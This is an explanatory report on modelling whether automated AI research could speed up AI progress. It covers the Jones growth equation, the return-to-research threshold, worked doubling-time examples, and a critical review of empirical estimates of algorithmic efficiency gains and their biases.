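# Data sources and modelling problems in estimating how automated AI research affects AI progress

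## The question and the growth model behind most answers

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the AI research and development work that people did before. The companies that build AI models already use these models to write code, run experiments and summarise papers, and the results go into the next model. This creates a feedback loop, but it is an open question how strong the loop is and how much faster AI capabilities would improve if AI did much or all of AI research.

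Many forecasts depend on the answer. Forecasts that extend the trend of the past five years assume that the pace will stay roughly the same, and a strong feedback loop would make them far too slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, says it studies the loop because its risk assessments depend on how capable future systems will be. Nobody can yet observe a laboratory in which AI does all the research, so researchers have borrowed a growth model from economics, fitted it to past data, and used it to work out what would happen if AI replaced the human researchers.

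### The terms

AI models get better because developers use more compute (the work that computer chips do) and find better algorithms and data, which let them achieve more with the same compute. *Software progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. *Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed, so A doubles when a capability that used to take 100 units of training compute takes 50. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the language model GPT-2 did in 2019.

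*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. A developer with four times last year's training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

The model's input is *research effort*, R, a single index that combines human labour, the compute used for research runs (*experimental compute*) and the labour of AI systems that do or assist research. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more research effort brings half a per cent more progress, the elasticity is 0.5.

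### The law of motion

Most of the models start from an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was concerned with technology in whole economies, but the same form serves for AI software. In units that make the constant equal to one, it is

Ȧ = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where Ȧ is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. The exponents are easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

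Ȧ/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. In practice, some researchers try the same idea at the same time or wait for one another's results, which lowers λ. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term Ord (2026) also uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

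The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. They become harder to find because nobody can find the same idea twice and researchers tend to take the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain if β = 1, and cuts it by about 29 per cent if β = 0.5.

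Hold R fixed, then, and progress slows down. It never quite stops in this model, but each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. For A to keep growing at a steady percentage, research effort has to grow as well, just fast enough for the rise in R^λ to cancel the rise in A^β. Writing g for growth rates, that means λ·g_R = β·g_A, or

g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

This ratio is the *return to research*: the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort yields in the long run. If research effort doubles every year and r is 1.3, A goes through 1.3 doublings a year, which is a factor of about 2.5. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with the ones here, although his threshold falls in the same place.)

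The parameter r is appealing because researchers can try to estimate it now, from the record of human research, before any laboratory has handed its research over to AI.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. If a doubling of A lets the same chips do twice as much research work, then R = kA for some constant k. Put that into the growth equation and it becomes

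Ȧ/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether growth accelerates. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up without outside help. If r < 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress dwindles. If r = 1, growth is exponential. Intuitively, each doubling of A doubles research effort, which then produces r further doublings of A.

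Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the same race with a toy model that needs no exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and the following ones come faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time the workforce doubles, and slows if it grows by more.

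Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean progress that speeds up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. A *software intelligence explosion* is the special case in which software progress alone drives the acceleration, on fixed hardware.

The argument depends heavily on the step R = kA, which is less certain than the algebra around it. A measures how little compute it takes to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how little compute it takes to run one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases. If better software reduces the compute needed to run models, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion, almost by definition. If it reduces the compute needed to train them, the developer gets a better model but no extra copies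 of it. Proportionality then also requires the effective number of researchers to rise in line with those gains, an assumption that Chan and colleagues describe as potentially questionable.

Tadepalli objects to using a single index R. In such an index, enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, AI must both become cheaper to run and learn to do a larger share of research tasks, and the slower of these two improvements limits the rate of progress. Ord notices the same gap in the standard model but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound because it counts only gains in efficiency, while AI could also work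 on becoming more intelligent.

Ord and Tadepalli disagree partly because they start from different points. Ord has in mind AI that already does research as well as people do, so any further gain in intelligence is a bonus. Tadepalli starts earlier, with AI that cannot yet do every task, where a missing ability can hold back any number of copies. The standard model therefore seems more reliable for the period after full automation than for the period leading up to it.

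Research effort also includes experimental compute, which does not grow when hardware is fixed. If a one per cent rise in A therefore brings only half a per cent more research effort, the threshold moves from r = 1 to r = 2. The actual shift depends on how well extra AI labour can substitute for extra experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution.

### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A, β = 1, and the first doubling of A takes 8 months. Under the growth equation, each doubling then takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. This factor is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, at r = 1.3 and 2^(0.3), or about 1.23, at r = 0.7.

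| Time taken, in months | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second doubling | 9.8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Third doubling | 12.1 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Fifth doubling | 18.4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Tenth doubling | 52 | 8 | 1.2 |
| All ten doublings | 242 | 80 | 37 |

Ten doublings, which raise A about a thousandfold, take about three years in the right-hand column and twenty in the left. The columns are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings take 14.5 months in the fastest case and 17.8 in the slowest. The table supports Ord's warning that these models are extremely sensitive near the threshold while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. After a year, an observer might well not know whether progress was following the left-hand or the right-hand column.

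The return to research determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the size of the change from one doubling to the next also depends on β. In the example, β = 1 and r = 1.3 imply λ = 1.3, which means that researchers working side by side help each other more than they get in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both rule this out by capping λ at 1. If r stays at 1.3 but λ = 1 and β = 0.77, each doubling takes 0.85 times as long as the last. Forethought also leaves out duplicated effort in its own figures by setting λ = 1, so an r of 0.7 makes each doubling 35 per cent longer than the last there, compared with 23 per cent in the table.

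### The date at which A becomes infinite

At r = 1.3 the doubling times form a geometric series, 8 + 6.5 + 5.3 + 4.3 and so on, in which every term is 0.81 times the one before. Such a series has a finite sum even with infinitely many terms:

8 / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 43 months

So in the model, A passes every finite level before month 43. (With λ = 1 and β = 0.77, the date would be month 54.) If r is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so there is no such date.

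Nobody should take the date literally. By the sixth doubling, the model allows less than three months for the work, and Chan and colleagues note that a single frontier training run can take three months or more. By the thirtieth doubling, when A is a billion times its starting value, the model allows 14 hours. Ord generalizes this. Any loop in which AI builds better AI needs some time to complete each round, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so A stays finite no matter how much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time.

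Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must drop below 1 at some point because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before that. They add that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question here. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literally infinite progress. He treats the date on which the model reaches infinity as a sign that something outside the model must change the growth before then.

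The model may still describe the period before it breaks down, and Chan and colleagues use it this way. Using recent estimates of λ and β, they calculate that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, and that the pace of software progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. This depends on the large assumption that the return does not fall and no other bottleneck appears, but a prediction about eighteen months can at least be checked against events.

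### Where the model came from

The idea of the loop is much older than its use in growth models. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes, that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified a version of it in 1985. If computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and after four years speed is infinite. This is the series from the worked example with a factor of 0.5 and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

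Jones added that allowance ten years later, for reasons unrelated to machines. Many growth models of the time implied that economies with more research should grow faster, and Jones pointed out that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. In his revised version, the long-run growth rate depends on factors outside the model, including population growth, and growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. When A itself supplies the researchers, increases in A counteract that fading.

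Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, added AI to this family of models and considered the possibility of a singularity. One of their themes, taken from the economist William Baumol, is that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In AI research, a few such tasks could hold up all the others. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) showed how strong the fishing-out of ideas has been in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping progress at the same rate has taken substantially more research labour over time. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which centres on compute, was an early formal model of how an AI takeoff (a rapid passage to far more capable systems) might unfold.

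The equation had a respectable record before forecasters applied it to AI, but economists built that record by studying human researchers in fields that moved more slowly than AI.

### Help, full automation and acceleration

People often discuss this under the name "recursive self-improvement", but METR found that writers use the term differently. Some mean any feedback from AI into AI research, others mean fully autonomous improvement, and others mean growth that is faster than exponential. Evidence for one of these may not establish the others.

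The weakest claim is that AI helps research, which is already true. In the law of motion, a one-time gain in productivity raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI tools permanently double every researcher's productivity. The growth rate of A jumps by a factor of 2^λ, but because A then rises faster, the easy ideas run out sooner, and the growth rate falls back to r times the growth rate of research effort. A stays higher than it would have been without the tools, but its proportional lead stops growing. Acceleration lasts only if AI keeps raising research productivity.

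Full automation means that no step of the research needs a person. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from *automatability*, where AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but slow adoption or regulation might keep people in the job. A fully automated laboratory still slows down if r is below 1, so machines designing machines need not lead to the explosion that Good took for granted. But the slowdown could start from a very high speed. Forethought supposes that software doubles in the first month after full automation. With r = 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

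Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on the strength of the loop, and it can do so without full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough and AI labour becomes cheap quickly enough. Acceleration in A also doesn't guarantee acceleration in everything that people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms and A accelerates, but the broader abilities that matter to the economy lag behind for lack of data.

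### What an estimate has to measure

Because r is the ratio of software progress to growth in research effort, any estimate needs a figure for each, and an error in either changes the result. Suppose research effort doubles in a year and A triples, which is 1.58 doublings. Then r is 1.58, well above the threshold. If A actually rose only 1.7-fold, r is below 0.8, and the forecast changes from acceleration to slowdown.

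Research effort is no easier to measure, because the index has to combine staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. They found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems for research.

An estimate also has to account for compute. A shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Compute also grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on larger training runs. Chan and colleagues expect this to push estimates of r upwards.

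The remaining quantity is how much AI adds to research effort as models improve. The algebra above set this contribution proportional to A, but before full automation researchers have to measure it. METR regards the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain in the chain.

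## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Estimating the return to research requires knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, grows. A laboratory can count its chips and time its training runs, but it cannot directly measure the quality of its software, and outsiders have even less information. Researchers therefore infer the growth rate by measuring how much more capable models have become, estimating how much of the gain growth in training compute explains, and attributing the rest to software.

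Economists measure technology in much the same way. They take the growth of a country's output, subtract what extra workers and machines can account for, and call the remainder *total factor productivity*. The remainder includes both better technology and any mistakes in counting the workers and machines. Estimates of software progress have the same weakness. If a developer used more compute than outsiders believe, the uncounted compute shows up in the estimate as better software.

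### The subtraction

In growth rates, the calculation is

growth of A = (growth of capability ÷ elasticity of capability with respect to training compute) − growth of training compute

METR's *time horizon*, for example, measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that one per cent more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 per cent if the software stays the same. At that elasticity, a 3.3-fold longer horizon takes about 14 times as much effective compute. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimate that training compute grows four-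 to fivefold a year. If it grew fourfold, software improvements must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

Small changes in the inputs change the estimate a lot. Software contributes a factor of 2.8 if compute grows fivefold, but 4.9 if compute grows fourfold and the elasticity is 0.40.

Whitfill and colleagues do the calculation more carefully, fitting growth rates to the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates, and also get about 3.5× a year. Their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×. They took the elasticity from only two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and warn that it may not hold for others.

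### Three numbers for each model

Estimating how fast AI software improves requires the training compute, capability score and release date of every model in the sample. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains in a 2026 essay on software progress that only the date is easy to get. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so others have to estimate it.

Capability is hard to measure over long periods because each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 is far more capable than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, is too easy to distinguish the later models o1 and o3, which would both score close to full marks. No single benchmark can measure progress from GPT-2 to o3.

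### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by stitching many benchmarks together. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

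score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

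A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent. Scores outside that range give little information about how far a model's capability is above or below a benchmark's difficulty.

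Benchmark scores alone don't determine the units of the capability scale, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two models. Only the differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as big a step as going from 140 to 150. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Even old models' scores can change later, because new results change the whole fit.

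The index uses neither compute nor release dates. This matters for the subtraction because an index that assumed models improve steadily with compute couldn't be used to find out how much compute contributes. When Ho and colleagues plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, they find a roughly straight line, which the index does not assume.

A single number hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. The predictions still fit most benchmarks with plenty of data fairly well, so the index seems good enough for measuring a trend, though only in the abilities that the chosen benchmarks test.

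### Following the compute needed for a fixed capability

The simplest way to use these three numbers is to hold capability fixed and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. Anson Ho calls this "lines on a graph". An analyst chooses a narrow band of capability scores, starts with the earliest model in it, and adds each later model that reached the band with less training compute than any before it. The analyst then plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line falls tenfold in a year, software progress at that capability level is 10× a year.

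Each line has only a handful of points, often a few months apart, which can badly distort the estimated rate of improvement. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If training compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall roughly 244 million-fold in a year (5 to the power of 12). Software did not improve that fast. The gap in compute arose because two companies released very different models at about the same time.

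The most extensive use of this method is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In it, Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median slope was 16× a year and a weighted average was 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title.

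Scher's full results show where the difference comes from. The compute needed to reach 40 points on the index fell 16.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 points fell 30,000-fold a year. The higher figure is based on six models released over less than seven months, during which the fitted line drops about 340-fold, equivalent to 30,000-fold over a full year. Without Grok 3, the first model in the series, the slope is still about 3,000-fold a year. Excluding the 45-point threshold lowers the weighted average from 57× to about 25× but barely changes the median, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

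Ho and colleagues found the same instability when they tried the method as a cross-check. The estimated rate was 300× a year for models scoring between 1.3 and 1.6 on their original scale, but 10× a year for models scoring between 1.4 and 1.7, even though the two bands overlap by two-thirds. Across ten bands, the estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median near 10×. Ho and colleagues consider these figures quite unreliable.

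More data would not remove every difficulty, because estimates also depend on the performance threshold chosen. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used a fixed threshold in 2020, when they retrained 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy threshold makes software look unimportant, since an old model can reach it with a bit more compute. If the threshold is hard enough, no realistic amount of compute would get the old model there, so software seems to explain almost all of the improvement.

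### Fitting capability, compute and time together

The alternative is to write down an equation that links capability, compute and time, and to fit it to all the models at once. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), the paper that later work usually compares itself with. They measured capability by *loss*, the error a model makes in predicting text, which is lower in better models. In simplified notation their equation is

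loss = L₀ + a/(pN)^x + c/(qD)^y

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that no model can avoid. The factors p and q stand for software. They grow by a fixed percentage every year, so a model with the same N and D does better if it is newer. The fit gave a fall in required compute of about 3× a year for 2012–2023, which is a halving every eight months or so. It covers only *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

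For benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues use a simpler equation:

C = k · log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of the software. The first step is to estimate k within families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in size, so that software cannot explain the differences. Three families, all Meta's, had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The second step is to use this k to calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rises. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year, so software progress is estimated at 6× a year.

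Because k is in the exponent, the estimated rate of software improvement depends heavily on it. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate can be calculated from k. The table compares this rough calculation with the published estimates.

| Where k comes from | k | Rough sum | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 24× | 20× |
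| Average of three families | 0.168 | 6.6× | 6× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 3.9× | 4× |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 3.0× | 2.7× |

The rough calculation uses the same growth in capability and compute in every row, yet it reproduces nearly the whole spread. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a larger training run helps. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low LLaMA 3.1 value but have no strong reason to exclude it. The pooled value in the last row is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better software, and a comparison across all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute. Ho and colleagues' range is 1× to 50× when it includes the uncertainty within each model family.

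Another option was to use a standard regression to split the improvement between compute and release date. This gives 20× a year, but because compute and software improved together, the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

### Which estimates measure the same thing

| Estimate | What it follows | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Compute needed for a given text-prediction loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, on updated data) |
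| Whitfill and colleagues | Software behind the METR time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Software of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, best software | Models with the highest b at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | Compute needed to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Anson Ho | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

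Whitfill and colleagues and the main method of Ho and colleagues come closest to measuring the same improvement in the software behind leading models, though one scores the models by task length and the other by benchmarks. Their estimates are 3.5× and 6×, each well within the other's range. The 2024 paper makes a similar estimate for an earlier period but leaves out everything after pre-training.

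MIRI measures *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Unlike pioneers, followers know that the goal is achievable, and they may be able to use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Catch-up progress is useful for judging how soon a dangerous capability might spread, but the growth model needs the rate at which better software would advance the best models on a given amount of compute. Scher explicitly separates the two questions and says that the post is about catch-up. Using 60× as the growth rate of A in the growth model would therefore be a mistake, even if 60× were exactly right.

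A reader of Scher's post argued that models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result, since their developers had made up for inefficient software with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. The reader withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the method overestimates catch-up, partly because newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks.

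### Where the errors come from

Missing compute figures can make estimates of software progress too high or too low. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 because there is no good public estimate of its training compute. It would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute than Grok 3. If so, including it would make the trend line for that level start lower and fall less steeply. Leaving out an efficient later model would make the line too shallow.

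Ignoring the compute a developer spent outside the final training run causes a more one-sided error. When a large model generates training data for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they overestimate software progress. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main sample for this reason, but companies often don't say which models they distilled. Even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

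*Post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model, biases estimates of software progress in both directions. The 2024 paper leaves out its benefits and so understates total progress. The newer studies include some of them, because benchmark scores reflect the finished model, but public data on the compute used in this phase are too sparse to subtract it properly. Where that compute has grown, the residual overstates software progress. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, so training compute is no longer all the compute needed to reach a score.

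The gains could be large. Anson Ho's essay includes a rough estimate that early reasoning models brought a tenfold efficiency gain on the science and mathematics benchmarks GPQA and MATH. It also includes Anthropic's figure of 3× a year for post-training, which the company calls informal and gives no reasoning for.

Training aimed at benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. A gap of constant size would not affect the estimated rate of progress, but if the whole gap had opened within one year and fed fully into the scores, the 6× estimate for that year would be closer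 to 3×. The test may well miss some targeting, since a developer can train for a type of task without publishing a score on that benchmark.

### The assumption that all laboratories have equally good software

The most serious objection is that the factors p and q in the 2024 equation depend only on the date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this implies Anthropic, xAI and a university group all have equally good software in any given year. But some laboratories have better software than others, and laboratories probably choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their software is.

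This distorts the exponents. If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, the effects of both are counted as the effect of data, because the equation includes data but not software quality. The exponent y then comes out too high, and the estimate of software progress too low. If laboratories with excellent software instead collect less data because they can win with a modest amount, data looks less useful than it is, y comes out too low, and software progress is overestimated. Whitfill sees reasonable arguments for both patterns.

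One comparison suggests that the 2024 paper overstates the growth rate of software. The paper's value of y is around 0.04, compared with around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed and vary the data. The method divides by y to convert a yearly improvement in loss into an equivalent amount of data, so a value nine times too small makes the estimated growth rate nine times too large.

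The correction applies to the exponential growth rate, not the annual multiple, because dividing 3× by nine would mean that software got worse. Dividing the growth rate by nine reduces 3× a year to about 1.13× a year and lengthens the halving time from eight months to six years.

Whitfill calls the argument from the factor of nine very much a first pass, because the two values of y could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also simulated data with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The method estimated 16.5 per cent when the unobserved part of software quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

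The newer studies are less exposed to selection bias because they estimate the effect of compute from families of models with the same software. This requires assuming that Meta's or Alibaba's models respond to compute in the same way as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Some selection bias remains in any study of models that companies decided to build, because laboratories choose their compute with their own software in mind.

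### Does "several times per year" hold up?

Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls Whitfill's point potentially quite devastating and the evidence as a whole pretty shoddy. He still thinks that software improves several-fold per year, and his best guess is 10×. He argues that different approaches all allow for fast progress and that this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Figures from computer vision and AI companies are also consistent with fast progress.

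He also makes one comparison that needs no large dataset. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models, this implies progress of 2–5× a year.

The agreement between approaches is weaker support than it looks because Whitfill and colleagues, Scher, and Ho and colleagues all use compute figures from Epoch AI, so an error there would affect all three. Other evidence uses different data but measures something slightly different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The Gundlach estimate is based on the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it is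 more informative about the cost of using models than about training them. The gpt-oss comparison has a separate problem, since the model may have learned from a larger one.

Whitfill's correction is the only one here that could overturn the claim. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce even 10× a year to about 1.3×. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain since GPT-2, or about 2.5× a year, whereas 1.13× a year would have produced a gain of only 2.4× over the same seven years. Their estimate follows one fixed target and does not depend on the disputed exponent. It concerns a small, old model and measures catch-up, so it cannot confirm the rate for today's best models, but it does make the full factor of nine hard to believe.

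Smaller errors could still matter. If the true figure is 2× a year, an estimate of 6× overstates the growth rate by a factor of 2.6, and an estimate of 3.5× overstates it by a factor of 1.8. Errors of that size are entirely possible given how much k varies between families. A rate of at least 2× a year therefore seems likely, and 3× to 6× is a fair reading of the studies of leading models. Anson Ho's 10× relies more on judgement, particularly about post-training, where data are scarcest.

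The return to research counts doublings of A. Ho's estimate of 10× a year equals 3.3 doublings a year, with an 80% interval of 1 to 5.6.

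## What the measured software gains consist of

Even an exact growth rate for A would not show how much automated researchers could add to it. If the gains come from people inventing better algorithms, more researchers should bring more gains. But some of the gains may come from a few old inventions that save more compute the larger the training run is. Those gains would stop if hardware stayed fixed, no matter how many researchers a laboratory had. Other gains may come from better training data, part of which companies buy from human experts.

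### What small experiments can explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old and new designs to find out which inventions mattered. They started from a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure from the 2024 paper on language models discussed above.

They first built a tiny *Transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped its components for older or newer ones and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than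 5 per cent. The largest gains were about 1.9× each, and came from changing the optimiser and from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it.

These savings also overlap, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what they contribute. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components gave a predicted gain of 3.4×, but a Transformer with all four old components needed only 1.3 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

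The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. At about 10^15 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure compute), the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues combined this gain with estimates from other studies: 2× for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into units. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

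### Gains that grow with the training run

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + a · T^(−α)

Here T is training compute and 1.9 is the unavoidable loss. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. It rises from 7.9× at 10^15 FLOP to about 29× at 3 × 10^16. (The first version of the paper had 6.3× and 26×.)

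The early Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later components barely changed the slope.

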